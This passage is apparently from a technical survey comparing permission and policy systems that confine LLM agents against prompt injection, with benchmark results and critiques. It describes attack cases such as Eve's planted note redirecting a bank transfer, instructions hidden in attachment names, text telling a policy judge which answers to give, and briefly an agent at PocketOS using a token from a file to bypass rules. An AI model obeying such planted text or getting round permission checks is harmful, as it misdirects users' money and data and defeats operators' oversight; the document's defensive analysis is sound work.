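A policy change is a narrowing if the new policy allows only calls that the old policy also allows. Any other change is an expansion. The solver looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't. If no such call exists, Progent applies the change automatically. An expansion needs approval, and the operator can set Progent to approve all expansions, refuse them all, decide based on the tool, or ask a person.

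Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement: without an approval, the set of permitted calls can only stay the same or shrink. The guarantee concerns the size of the set and doesn't show that the remaining calls are the right ones. Three possible changes to the email rule show the difference:

| Policy before | Policy after | Kind of change | Needs approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
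| No email | Email the address on file | Expansion | yes |
| Email anyone | Email the address on file | Narrowing | no |
| Email anyone | Email only an address from a planted remark | Narrowing | no |

In the last row, an attacker has misled the model into blocking the customer's address and keeping the attacker's. Progent would apply this change without asking anyone. The old policy already allowed email to the attacker, so the change grants no new permission, but the check doesn't stop the email either. A first policy should therefore leave out any tool whose proper arguments are still unknown, even though adding it later will require approval. The paper's own example instead lets the agent message anyone on Slack for one step, until a lookup supplies the user's name.

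An operator can also write a generic policy that applies to every task and that the model can't change. Progent checks each call against this policy first, and uses the task's policy only for calls that the generic policy neither allows nor forbids. A generic rule against changing bank details therefore works as the forbidden set D.

Under Shi and colleagues' algorithm, a call that the generic policy doesn't mention goes through if the task's policy allows it, even though they state that the combined policy never allows more than the generic one. The operator therefore has to write the role ceiling R as prohibitions, as in Cedar. A generic allow rule also overrides the task's policy, so if the rule lets agents read every invoice, the model can't narrow that to invoice 1042.

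Progent's conditions can test only a call's arguments. The 17:00 deadline needs another mechanism.

### What Progent's results measure

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the model that writes the policies. The latest version of the paper reports these figures:

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no changes | 2.5% |
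| Progent approves every expansion | 1.0% |
| A careful person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

In the automatic settings, agents completed about as many tasks as they did without a defense. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

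Shi and colleagues present the headline figure of 1.0% as a worst case because it assumes a careless user who approves everything. In that setting the solver's verdict has no effect, since expansions and narrowings both go ahead. The figure therefore shows that GPT-4o drafts good policies for these tasks and that Progent enforces them, but it provides little evidence about how well monotonic confinement works.

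The 0% follows almost directly from how Shi and colleagues defined the reviewer, as someone who would never approve an unrestricted payment tool or a malicious recipient. Anthropic's study of approval prompts showed that real reviewers are less dependable. They would at least get few requests from Progent, because only 6% of the policy changes were expansions.

Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different hotel. They argue that no rule about tool calls could stop these attacks, because they use only permissions that the task needs. The hotel recommendations that still got past PCAS were similar.

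### A policy from trusted text only

Conseca, a Google prototype described in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), takes a stricter approach. A model writes one policy for each request without access to any tool results. It uses the request, the tools' documentation and context that the developer has chosen to trust, such as usernames and the date. Ordinary code then checks each of the agent's actions against that policy.

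In one example, Alice asks the agent to get her unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The model writes rules that forbid deleting email and allow sending it if the sender is Alice, the recipient's address is at work.com and the subject contains "urgent". It also writes a reason for each rule so that a person can check it.

The example shows why somebody should check the rules. The written reason limits recipients to the list of work users, but the pattern accepts any address at the company. The condition on the subject line is also weak, because the agent writes the subject line.

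Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 file and email tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro, averaging over five trials:

| Policy | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 of 20 |
| Fixed policy that allows everything except deletion | 12.2 of 20 |
| Conseca | 12.0 of 20 |
| Fixed policy that forbids every change | 0 of 20 |

They also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorise email. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one where the user had told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. That is sensible behaviour, but the test used only one planted email, and Tsai and Bagdasarian call the results preliminary.

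A policy model that isn't shown tool results can't determine which actions to allow for a request like "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email", because it can't read the email. Progent handles a similar request by first allowing a search for the email, then expanding the policy to match its contents. But those contents may come from an attacker, so the approval matters most in this kind of task.

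The trusted context can also contain an attack. The prototype treats file names as trusted, so an outsider could get instructions to the policy model by putting them in the name of an attachment and getting the user to save it.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also objects that Conseca's guarantee assumes the policy model is safe, and that an agent under an attacker's influence could combine individually harmless actions into a harmful sequence. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that Conseca checks each action without regard to earlier ones. PCAS's event record addresses this problem.

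### One payment tool, two payments

In *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), a model answers five questions for each tool call by choosing from fixed lists of values, and a fixed policy turns the answers into a decision. The same policy applies to every task, and no model writes any rules.

Their main example is a bank transfer. Alice asks her agent to refund Bob an overpayment of $1,500. To do so, the agent reads her recent transactions. One of them comes from Eve, an attacker, and carries a note that impersonates Alice and tells the agent to send $1,500 to Eve. If the agent follows the note, it calls the same payment tool with the same amount, so a rule that only allows or blocks the tool can't stop Eve without also stopping the refund. MetaPermit distinguishes the two transfers like this:

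| Question | Transfer to Eve | Transfer to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user want an action? | true | true |
| How clear is the user's goal? | clear | clear |
| How risky is the action? | high | high |
| Does the tool serve the goal? | direct | direct |
| Do the arguments fit the request? | misaligned | aligned |
| Decision | refuse (rule 4) | allow (rule 8) |

The policy applies the first rule that matches:

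1. Refuse if the user doesn't want an action.
2. Refuse if the goal is incomprehensible.
3. Refuse if the tool doesn't serve the goal.
4. Refuse if the arguments don't fit the request.
5. Refuse if the goal is ambiguous and the risk is high.
6. Refuse if the risk is high and the tool is merely helpful.
7. Allow if the risk is low.
8. Allow if the goal is clear and the tool is direct or a prerequisite.
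9. Refuse everything else.

After refusing the transfer to Eve, MetaPermit sends the agent an explanation. The agent can then make the transfer to Bob.

This example is relatively easy because the note names a recipient unrelated to the request. In a harder case, Eve's note would say "Bob here, I've changed banks" and give her own account number. The model's instructions let it accept a value that appears only in a tool result if the user's task needs it, and a refund does need an account number. The decision then depends on whether the model treats the note as genuine. A bank or finance system with a list of verified payees could check the account number without a model.

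### Results on AgentDojo and AgentDyn

Ma and colleagues ran 7,545 attacked cases on AgentDojo and on *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. In each test, the same model served as the agent and as the judge, which interprets the task for the defence. They compared MetaPermit with CaMeL and IPIGuard, which both plan before the agent reads untrusted data. CaMeL has a model write the task as a program, and IPIGuard has a model map out the tool calls.

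| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, MiniMax-M2.7 | Tasks completed, MiniMax-M2.7 | Attacks that succeeded, Qwen3-235B | Tasks completed, Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.85% | 62.8% | 26.49% | 62.4% |
| CaMeL | 0.27% | 25.8% | 0.46% | 42.2% |
| IPIGuard | 0.91% | 30.3% | 3.14% | 42.0% |
| MetaPermit | 0.08% | 53.9% | 0.00% | 50.1% |

Ma and colleagues examined all six cases that make up the 0.08% and found that no attack took effect, because the attacker's text appeared only in the model's reasoning, where the model rejected it.

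MetaPermit's effect on task completion differed greatly between the benchmarks, which the averages don't show. With Qwen3-235B, the agent completed 64.7% of the attacked AgentDojo cases without a defence and 71.2% with MetaPermit, presumably because fewer attacks diverted it. On AgentDyn, its completion rate fell from 58.5% to 14.5%. With MiniMax-M2.7, the rate also fell far more on AgentDyn, from 47.2% to 27.6%. AgentDyn includes third-party instructions that the agent may properly follow. A judge that treats everything the user didn't mention as untrusted will probably refuse many of the calls needed to carry out those instructions.

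*MetaPermit* claims to improve task completion by up to 109% over earlier defences, but the 109% figure comes from the comparison with CaMeL on MiniMax-M2.7, where CaMeL often stopped after one or two tool calls and completed no AgentDyn tasks. Ma and colleagues say that the results for both rivals depend heavily on the model. The comparison shows that MetaPermit has the advantage of being easier to run on an arbitrary model, but it doesn't show the best that CaMeL can do.

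### Five answers or one verdict

A simpler design would ask the model outright whether to allow the call. Ma and colleagues compared MetaPermit with such a guard on samples of the same cases:

| Measure | MetaPermit | Direct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.20% | 0.61% |
| Tasks completed, MiniMax-M2.7 | 45.7% | 42.0% |
| Attacks that succeeded, Qwen3-235B | 0.00% | 0.25% |
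| Tasks completed, Qwen3-235B | 29.3% | 12.8% |

The MetaPermit paper attributes the difference to the form of the answer and says that nothing else differed. But the prompts in its appendix also differ. MetaPermit's prompt explains at length which inputs are untrusted, warns about planted instructions and defines every value. The guard's prompt is a short paragraph with none of this. Better instructions could account for some or all of the gap, and a fair test would give the guard the same explanation.

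Using separate questions also lets the operator see which answer led MetaPermit to wrongly refuse a call, and which rule used that answer.

The judge's answers vary between runs, so an operator can't predict what a user will experience, even though the policy is deterministic. Ma and colleagues submitted each of 50 calls to the judge 20 times with identical inputs. All five answers stayed the same for only 6% of the calls. The final decision stayed the same for 21 calls (42%), compared with 16 (32%) for the direct guard, which is the source of the claim that MetaPermit is 31% more consistent. For the other 29 calls, MetaPermit allowed the action in some runs and refused it in others.

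### Referring a decision to a person

If a judge can be this inconsistent, it would help to know when to distrust it. Fleming and colleagues propose two triggers for bringing in a person. The operator gives each tool s a risk score ρ(s), and the risk R of a task combines the scores of the tools that it uses, for example by taking the highest. The model also estimates its own uncertainty v, from 0 (certain) to 1. A security officer must review the task if

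R > θ_risk or v > θ_uncertainty

where the operator sets both thresholds. Otherwise the system issues a short-lived token with the permissions in Π(t).

They work through two cases with thresholds of 8.0 and 0.6:

| | Contain a database breach | Post a count of new sales leads |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and risk scores | change firewall 9.5, restore database 7.0 | read sales leads 3.0, post to Slack 2.0 |
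| R (highest score) | 9.5 | 3.0 |
| v | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Result | a person reviews, then a token for about 10 minutes | automatic approval |

These numbers are illustrative. Fleming and colleagues report no experiment, and they leave matching the uncertainty estimates to how often the model is wrong for future work.

The risk score is the more dependable trigger, since the operator sets ρ in advance. Fleming and colleagues have the model calculate R, but ordinary code could do this by taking the highest score, and then no planted text could change it. But the score is assigned to the tool, so Alice's refund to Bob and the transfer to Eve get the same score. A threshold low enough to flag the transfer also sends every refund to a person, who soon stops reading carefully, while a higher one lets both payments through without review.

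Measuring the judge's uncertainty could in principle separate such cases. Fleming and colleagues suggest running the judge several times, or running several different judges, and measuring how far they disagree. Ma and colleagues' repeated runs suggest that disagreement is common. If any disagreement triggered human review, a person would have had to review 29 of MetaPermit's 50 calls. Repetition also can't expose a mistake that the judge makes every time, because the runs would all agree.

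### When the judge is wrong

A judge can go wrong because an attacker's text influences it, or because it misunderstands an honest request. The four designs expose the judge to untrusted text to different degrees:

| Design | Untrusted text that the judge reads | What limits a misled judge | Tests of attacks on the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca | None, if the trusted context is clean | The policy stays fixed for the whole request | None |
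| Progent | Tool results, when it proposes a change | Expansions need approval | Three kinds of attack, with every expansion approved |
| MetaPermit | Results of all earlier tool calls | Five fixed lists of answers and a fixed policy | One prompt that reveals the rules, on 95 malicious calls |
| Fleming and colleagues' model | The agent's own description of its task | Referral of risky or uncertain tasks | None |

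The last design is the most vulnerable because a planted instruction can change how the agent describes its task. Fleming and colleagues recognise this risk but leave defending against it to future work.

Shi and colleagues wrote attacks that told Progent's policy model to allow the tools the attacker needed, and also used a program that searches for effective attacks automatically. Even with every expansion approved, the attacks' success rate rose only slightly. This is useful evidence that the policy model resists such attacks, though GPT-4o is an old model and newer attacks may work better.

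Ma and colleagues bypassed the agent and gave MetaPermit's judge 95 malicious calls, along with text that revealed the rules and told the judge which answers to give. The policy refused all 95, and the answers about the tool and its arguments were enough to block nearly every call. The text changed some answers, most often the one about risk, which moved in the attacker's favour in 16.8% of cases. Rules 5 and 6 depend on that answer, so the change could affect the decision when a task's request is ambiguous.

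In the same test, the answers about whether the user wants an action and how clear the goal is also changed in a few cases. This undermines Ma and colleagues' claim that retrieved text can't affect these answers because they depend only on the user's request. In the experiments, one model produced all five answers together after reading the earlier tool results, so the attacker's text could have influenced these two. The changes could also be random variation. Asking the two questions in a separate call that contains only the user's request would prevent retrieved text from affecting the answers.

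The results also depend on how good the judge is. With the much smaller Qwen3-8B as the judge, 1.5% of attacks succeeded overall and 5.8% succeeded in the banking tasks, which is too many for an agent that handles payments. The results with larger models also need some caution, because *AgentDyn* describes its attacks as relatively weak against the latest frontier models.

The tests are much less informative about honest misunderstandings, because their scores rarely show when an agent received more permission than it needed. Nobody compared the permissions that Progent or Conseca granted with those each task needed. How the judge interprets a vague request such as "sort out this customer's payment" therefore remains largely untested.

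Understanding a request perfectly does not establish that the user is allowed to make it. Zhou and Zhang make this point about Task Shield, which checks whether an agent's actions contribute to the user's task. They note that relevance does not independently grant authority. If the colleague from marketing clearly asks for the total of invoice 1043, or a clerk clearly asks the agent to change a customer's bank details, all of MetaPermit's answers will favour the request. Progent's generic policy can forbid the change to bank details regardless of the model's output. MetaPermit's published rules do not forbid it, so the operator would have to add a rule or enforce one elsewhere, for example with Cedar at the gateway.

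## A permission gate that predicts what each task needs

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) compared the permissions an agent received with those its task needed, across 100 office tasks. The tests of Progent and Conseca didn't make this comparison. The agent gets its permissions once, before it starts work, and no model judges its individual tool calls. The gate removed 84.4% of the risk-weighted access that an agent with every permission would have, but it left 23% of the tasks without a permission they needed.

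### How the gate decides

The gate has three parts:

- The role ceiling is a fixed list of permissions for each department.
- The classifier is a language model that predicts from the wording of a request which permissions the task needs.
- The prohibitions remove one permission from certain dangerous pairs.

The agent receives a permission only if the ceiling and the prediction both include it and no prohibition removes it. In the invoice task's notation, the ceiling is R and the prediction is T. The prohibitions work like D, but forbid combinations of actions instead of single actions. The classifier picks a set of permissions for each request, so the company doesn't need a role for every kind of job and avoids role explosion.

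The classifier finishes before the agent opens any document, so text in an invoice can't widen the agent's permissions. It also never reads the agent's account of its task. But a clerk might paste a stranger's email into the request, and Noyan acknowledges that the classifier will grant too much if an attacker has influenced the task description. The ceiling and the prohibitions would then be the only limits.

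Suppose the company keeps its invoices in a database. The invoice task then needs two of the 15 permissions in Noyan's scheme, `database_read` and `email_send_external`. Even a perfect prediction would let the agent read invoice 1043 and email any outside address, because the permissions don't distinguish between records or recipients. The agent couldn't change bank details, since the scheme has no permission for writing to a database. Enforcing the 17:00 deadline would need a separate mechanism.

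### Six hundred invented requests

The data come from an earlier paper, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026), which describes an invented software company called TechCorp. It has six departments: Finance, Security, Engineering, Customer Success, Legal and Compliance, and Data and Analytics. A language model generated 600 requests that staff might make, based on the company's policy, some with typos or end-of-quarter pressure. A separate call to a model then labelled each request with the fewest permissions it needed. The model that generated the requests did not have the list of permissions, so it couldn't phrase the requests to fit the labels.

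Each permission has a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk. Four have the highest weight, eight the middle one and three the lowest, so all 15 together weigh

4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31 units.

In the first version of the data, 46 requests needed something outside their department's ceiling. Noyan widened some ceilings, for example by letting Finance use the issue tracker, and clarified the policy elsewhere. After the model rewrote the requests, only three conflicts remained. This is a sensible way to find gaps in a policy, but it makes the ceilings fit these requests unusually well, and a real company couldn't rewrite its employees' requests to get the same fit.

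To check the labels, one reviewer labelled 60 requests without seeing the model's answers. Agreement between the reviewer and the model was 0.917 on Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1. The reviewer then read the model's justifications for the 20 disagreements and attributed ten to errors in the human label, eight to errors by the model and two to neither. This raised κ to 0.967. The later evaluation cites only the higher figure and describes it as independent re-annotation, although only the first step was independent.

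Even by the reviewer's final judgement, the model had chosen exactly the right permissions for only 85% of the requests. Most of its errors left out a permission the task needed. If the gate leaves out the same permission, the evaluation counts its answer as correct, so the true number of under-grants is probably somewhat higher than published.

### Thresholds and two classifiers

For each permission the classifier gives a confidence between 0 and 1, and the gate grants the permission if the confidence reaches a threshold. Riskier permissions have higher thresholds. Here is how two of the settings that Noyan tested would treat the invoice task, with invented confidence values:

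| Permission | Weight | Confidence | Thresholds 0.7 / 0.5 / 0.3 | Thresholds 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `database_read` | 3 | 0.93 | grant | grant |
| `email_send_external` | 3 | 0.76 | grant | refuse |
| `export_file` | 2 | 0.22 | refuse | refuse |
| `file_read_uploaded` | 1 | 0.35 | grant | refuse |

The looser thresholds give the agent the two permissions it needs and one it doesn't. The stricter ones withhold the extra permission, but the agent can't send the email.

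The main classifier is RoBERTa-large, an open text model with 355 million parameters, small enough for a company to run itself. Noyan trained it on 500 of the labelled requests, which took about 14 minutes on one graphics card, and kept the other 100 for testing. The rival was Claude Haiku 4.5, which received a description of the permissions and six examples. On F1, a score that combines how many grants were needed with how many needs the grants covered, they were practically tied at 0.881 and 0.886. They made different mistakes, though:

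| Classifier and thresholds | Over-granted units per task | Tasks short of a permission | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, 0.7 / 0.5 / 0.3 | 0.63 | 21% | 0.897 |
| RoBERTa-large, 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.53 | 21% | 0.915 |
| RoBERTa-large, 0.8 for all | 0.42 | 27% | 0.941 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.7 / 0.5 / 0.3 | 1.12 | 11% | 0.842 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.91 | 14% | 0.865 |
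| Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.8 for all | 0.67 | 22% | 0.895 |

Precision is the share of grants that the tasks needed, averaged over the 15 permissions. A much simpler classifier based on word frequencies left 43% of tasks without a permission they needed, so predicting permissions takes more than spotting keywords.

Noyan prefers RoBERTa-large for a security gate because an attacker can use an over-grant but not an under-grant. That is reasonable where the grants are dangerous. At Noyan's recommended thresholds (0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4), switching to Haiku would let seven more tasks in every 100 go ahead, but it would also grant 38 more units of unneeded access across those 100. Many operators would accept that trade-off for an agent that mostly reads internal documents.

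The near-tie doesn't show that a small trained model can match the best general ones, because Haiku 4.5 is itself a small model from 2025, although Noyan calls it a frontier model. RoBERTa-large also had 500 examples of how the labelling model tends to decide, while Haiku had six, and the same model labelled the test set. The trained classifier still has practical advantages, since the company's requests stay on its own machines and a supplier's model update can't change how the classifier behaves.

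### What the 84.4% counts

With RoBERTa-large and the recommended thresholds, the assembled gate produced these results on the 100 test tasks:

| Arrangement | Units removed per task | Share of 31 units | Tasks short of a permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every permission for every task | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Role ceiling only | 8.65 | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier only | 26.11 | 84.2% | 21% |
| Ceiling and classifier | 26.15 | 84.4% | 23% |
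| Ceiling, classifier and prohibitions | 26.15 | 84.4% | 23% |

Noyan treats the gap between 27.9% and 84.4% as the excess access that comes from granting permissions by role. But the 27.9% involves no prediction and depends only on the role ceilings, which range from 16 units for Legal and Compliance to 26 for Engineering and Security. They average 22.35 units over the requests, 8.65 fewer than the full 31. The company is invented, and tighter roles would have raised the 27.9%. Few real agents hold every permission in their company, so the role ceiling is a better baseline. Measured from there, the classifier removed 17.5 of the 22.35 units, or 78.3%.

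The measure also has a more serious fault. For one task, let N be the permissions it needs, G the permissions the gate grants, and w the total weight of a set. The measure is

units removed = 31 − w(G).

N doesn't appear, so removing a permission scores the same whether or not the task needed it. The same quantity can be split up to show where the score comes from:

units removed = (31 − w(N)) − w(G − N) + w(N − G).

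The first part is what a perfect gate would remove. Over-grants, G − N, lower the score as they should. Under-grants, N − G, raise it. In the invoice task, where N weighs 6 units, the results would be:

| What the gate grants | Units removed | Can the agent finish? |
|---|---|---|
| Database and email | 25 (80.6%) | yes |
| Database, email and uploaded files | 24 (77.4%) | yes, with one over-grant |
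| Database only | 28 (90.3%) | no |

The grant that makes the task impossible gets the best score. Giving every task only the three lowest-risk permissions would also remove 28 units and beat Noyan's gate.

The effect explains why adding the ceiling to the classifier produced only a tiny gain. The ceiling removed a permission from two tasks, and both tasks needed the permission they lost. The classifier had apparently learned the departments' limits from its training data, so the ceiling had no over-grants left to correct.

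The published figures also show that the gate scored within one percentage point of a perfect gate, even though it failed nearly a quarter of its tasks. The classifier's over-grants averaged 0.53 units per task. The 23 tasks with something missing lacked at least one unit each, or at least 0.23 on average across all tasks. A perfect gate would therefore have removed at most 26.15 + 0.53 − 0.23 = 26.45 units per task, which is 85.3%. Noyan openly defines the measure as counting faulty restrictions and warns that readers must consider it together with the number of tasks left short.

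### The tasks left short

Before running the experiments, Noyan set a standard for a gate that blocks calls in a real company. The gate had to leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they needed, and its precision had to be at least 0.90. No combination of classifier and thresholds met both requirements. The 23% comes from only 100 test tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 16% and 32%, but that whole range is above the 10% limit. Haiku's loosest setting left exactly 10% of tasks short of a permission, with a precision of 0.697.

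The harm from an under-grant depends on what the agent does next. If it stops, the user's task goes unfinished. If it asks for more access, someone has to answer, and a department that gives its agents 200 tasks a day would face about 46 requests a day. Approval fatigue would probably set in, and people would approve permissions that the classifier had just refused. An under-grant can then become an over-grant, which weakens the argument that under-grants give an attacker nothing.

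Moving the thresholds trades one error for the other but doesn't remove either. At the settings where RoBERTa-large and Haiku tied on F1, RoBERTa-large granted too much access on 23% of tasks and too little on 21%. Some tasks may have had both errors, so between 56% and 77% received exactly the right access. Haiku granted too much on 42% and too little on 11%, so the range is 47% to 58%.

Larger models make the same two errors when they write their own permissions. In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, which used 120 terminal tasks with human-reviewed labels, frontier models often omitted file permissions a task needed while granting others that were unused or sensitive. Giving a model more time to reason only made it more consistent in its own kind of error. Splitting the job into two steps helped. The first step walks through the task and lists everything it needs,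 and the second checks each entry. RoBERTa-large scores all the permissions in a single pass, so it has no equivalent of the first step.

Noyan's gate did better in a trial calculation that replaced the classifier's decision on `email_send_external` with a fixed list of approved cases. Precision rose from 0.915 to 0.940, and the share of tasks missing a permission they needed fell from 21% to 18%. The remaining omissions were spread over twelve permissions, so a few more such lists wouldn't bring that share below 10%.

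A gate could also decide only the clear cases and ask the user about the rest. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) took this approach, using data from a user study. Its model predicted what people would allow, and its high-confidence predictions were correct 94.4% of the time. Overall accuracy was 66.9% without any record of a person's earlier choices. The study suggests that even a short record helps considerably, since one to four earlier choices improved accuracy by 10.8%. However, what people would allow can differ from what a task needs, because the same study found that people tend to allow too much.

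Some needs arise only after the classifier has read the request. In Noyan's example, an agent investigating an alert starts with the issue tracker, learns from the ticket that it must look at the source code, and then has to run that code to reproduce the fault. No classifier could reliably predict all this from "look into this alert". The test data don't account for tasks that grow in this way, so real work would probably produce more under-grants than the test did.

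Measuring only attack prevention would hide all of these failures. Surapani and colleagues want evaluations of least privilege to also count false denials and the burden on users, and note that researchers haven't agreed on criteria. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, point out that an agent can improve its excess-privilege score by doing less. They count an episode as a success only if the agent finishes the task, leaves the system in the right state and doesn't exceed its authority. By that measure, the success rate of a model they trained to use less authority rose from 64.36% to 98.48% on their own held-out tasks. Noyan's gate has no comparable figure because the evaluation compares predictions with labels, and no agent carried out any of the 600 requests.

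### Three forbidden pairs

Noyan wrote three prohibitions from the company's policy:

| If the agent would hold both | The gate removes | Exempt departments |
|---|---|---|
| Database reading and web requests | web requests | Data and Analytics |
| Database reading and outside email | outside email | Security, Customer Success, Finance, Data and Analytics |
| Reading uploaded files and web requests | web requests | none |

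The aim is to keep an agent from reading private data and then sending it out. The exemptions cover work that the policy explicitly allows, such as Finance writing to auditors and suppliers. The invoice task therefore passes, even though it combines a private record with an outside email.

These rules never removed anything when applied after the classifier, because RoBERTa-large didn't predict a forbidden pair for any of the 100 tasks, even at its loosest thresholds. Such predictions were unlikely, since the labels and the prohibitions come from the same policy and none of the requests was an attack. Noyan also tried the two database rules without their exemptions. The rules were triggered on seven tasks, correctly on one, and the share of tasks missing a permission they needed rose from 23% to 28%.

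With Haiku at its loosest thresholds, the prohibitions took effect on four tasks and removed something that three of them needed. The evidence that the prohibitions catch the mistakes of a loosely set classifier is therefore weak.

A backstop should be judged by what it does when the part in front of it fails, as Noyan rightly argues. So the evaluation also applied the prohibitions directly to the role ceilings, as if an attacker had bypassed the classifier completely:

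| Department | Ceiling | Ceiling after the prohibitions | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 26 | 23 (11.5% less) | 9 of 150 (6.0%) |
| Data and Analytics | 22 | 19 (13.6% less) | 28 of 90 (31.1%) |
| Security | 26 | 23 (11.5% less) | 20 of 90 (22.2%) |
| Customer Success | 21 | 21 | 0 of 120 |
| Finance | 19 | 19 | 0 of 90 |
| Legal and Compliance | 16 | 16 | 0 of 60 |

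Each reduction is three units, the weight of one permission. In this setting, the system is equivalent to a rule that agents in three departments may not make web requests. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed the web but not the other permission in the forbidden pair. For example, every department's ceiling includes uploaded files, so an analyst's agent lost web access whether or not anyone had uploaded a file. The other three departments' ceilings contain no forbidden pair, so those departments gained no protection.

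### Removing a pair in advance or blocking its second use

The alternative is to let the agent hold both permissions and refuse the second one when it tries to use it. For an analyst's agent with the full ceiling, the rule on uploaded files would then work like this:

| What the agent tries to do | Web access removed in advance | Second use blocked at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch exchange rates from the web | refuse | allow |
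| Read an uploaded file | allow | allow |
| Read the file, then make a web request | refuse the web request | refuse the web request |
| Make a web request, then read the file | refuse the web request | refuse to open the file |

Of the 57 tasks that the advance rule blocked, 56 don't use both halves of the pair and would go ahead. Noyan concludes that a company should apply the ceiling and the classifier in advance and the prohibitions at run time. The design is plausible, but Noyan didn't test it, because a test would have required an agent that performs the tasks and a record of the order of its calls.

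Blocking the second use gives up the advantage of withholding a credential, since an agent without one can't misuse or leak it, whatever goes wrong elsewhere. At run time the agent still has access to both, and the protection depends on an enforcement point that sees every call. An agent that finds another route, as the one at PocketOS did with a token from a file, gets around the rule.

The last row of the table shows that a rule about pairs that ignores order also blocks a harmless sequence. An agent that has only fetched exchange rates hasn't leaked anything, and could safely open the file if the gate then refused all web requests. An event record like the one PCAS keeps can be more exact.

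The rule must also account for data the agent read before its access ended. If the gate checked only current permissions, an agent could read a file, give up file access, and then send the contents over the web. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes marking the session to prevent this. Once an agent has had access to private data, its session stays marked until the agent's context is discarded, and any helper agent inherits the mark. The paper's rule forbids a session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside.

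Parkinson and colleagues concede that the rule blocks some legitimate work. An agent that has read both public comments and private code can't publish anything, even when its task is to move that code into a public repository. Opening a new session doesn't help if the new session has to read the same material. The owner must approve an exception, or a trusted process must clean the material before passing it on. The invoice task would also require an exception, because it needs all three things the rule keeps apart. The researchers illustrate their proposal with a short simulation but haven't tested it with agents, so nobody yet knows how often exceptions would be needed.

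### Coarse permissions and uncertain minimums

Noyan blames the gate's remaining errors mainly on coarse permissions. `database_read` covers both a table of public holidays and a table of salaries, and it accounts for 34% of the over-granted weight. Noyan would split it by how sensitive the data is. The 34% is weaker evidence than it appears, because the published shares work out to only about 24 over-grants in all, six of them for `database_read`. Coarse permissions also don't explain the under-grants spread across twelve other permissions.

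Splitting permissions would help with the invoice task, where the danger depends mainly on which record the agent reads and whom it emails. It would also make prediction harder, because each permission would have fewer training examples, and 500 requests are already few. Noyan's earlier data included a rating of each task's sensitivity, but the model's rating matched the reviewer's only 60% of the time. In the prohibition tests, all data had to be treated as the most sensitive kind.

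With finer permissions, a task may also have more than one minimal set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish, and counted a sufficient grant as minimal if no other sufficient grant allowed a strict subset of its operations. About 30% of the tasks Xu generated from Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, had at least two minimal grants, compared with 3.2% of the tasks built from Google's resources. For instance, to read a project's details in Google's BigQuery, an agent can use a permission that covers 286 operations, including writing, or a read-only one that covers 565. Which is safer depends on whether the operator worries more about damage or disclosure.

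Risk weights don't settle such cases. On Microsoft's four-level scale, a permission that reaches 355 endpoints has the same level as an alternative that reaches 11. Xu's tasks come from the structure of the tables, not from agents at work, so the 30% may not hold for everyday requests. But TechCorp had such a case too, because its customer records are in both Salesforce and a data warehouse copy, and a task could use either. Noyan wrote into the policy that agents should query the warehouse, which requires `database_read`. The labels therefore count Salesforce access as an over-grant, although an operator could sensibly have chosen the opposite.

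One person designed the gate, wrote the prohibitions, chose the weights and checked the labels. Noyan released the data, code and trained model, so others can redo the arithmetic and question individual labels. All six departments appear in both the training and test data, so this material doesn't show how the gate would treat a department it wasn't trained on. Leaving one department out of training would be an easy way to test this, and Noyan lists it as future work, along with hostile requests.

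The results do support one modest use, which Noyan calls observe-only mode. The agent keeps its department's full ceiling, and the gate only logs each call it would have refused. No task fails, so the 23% does no harm, and within a few weeks the company would have real requests to replace the invented ones. The company would get no protection in the meantime. It would also have to review the logs carefully, because an agent may use a permission that the task didn't need.

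## OAuth tokens: access that is narrow and expires

With OAuth, an operator can give the finance agent a credential that stops working at 17:00. Neither Noyan's gate nor Progent's rules can end access at a set time. Most large web services already use the OAuth standard to let a user give an outside application limited access without sharing a password. OAuth lets each service decide how narrow a credential can be.

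### How an agent gets a token

In the invoice task, the clerk is the user, and the program that runs the agent is the client. The finance system holds the invoice. A separate authorisation server issues access tokens, which the client sends with its requests. Each token has an expiry time and one or more scopes, which are labels such as `invoices.read` that each name a kind of access.

El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, set out the steps for an agent that uses tools over MCP. Applied to the finance agent, they are roughly these:

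1. The agent calls the finance system without a token. The system refuses and returns the address of its authorisation server, usually with a list of scopes.
2. The client requests the scopes that the agent wants.
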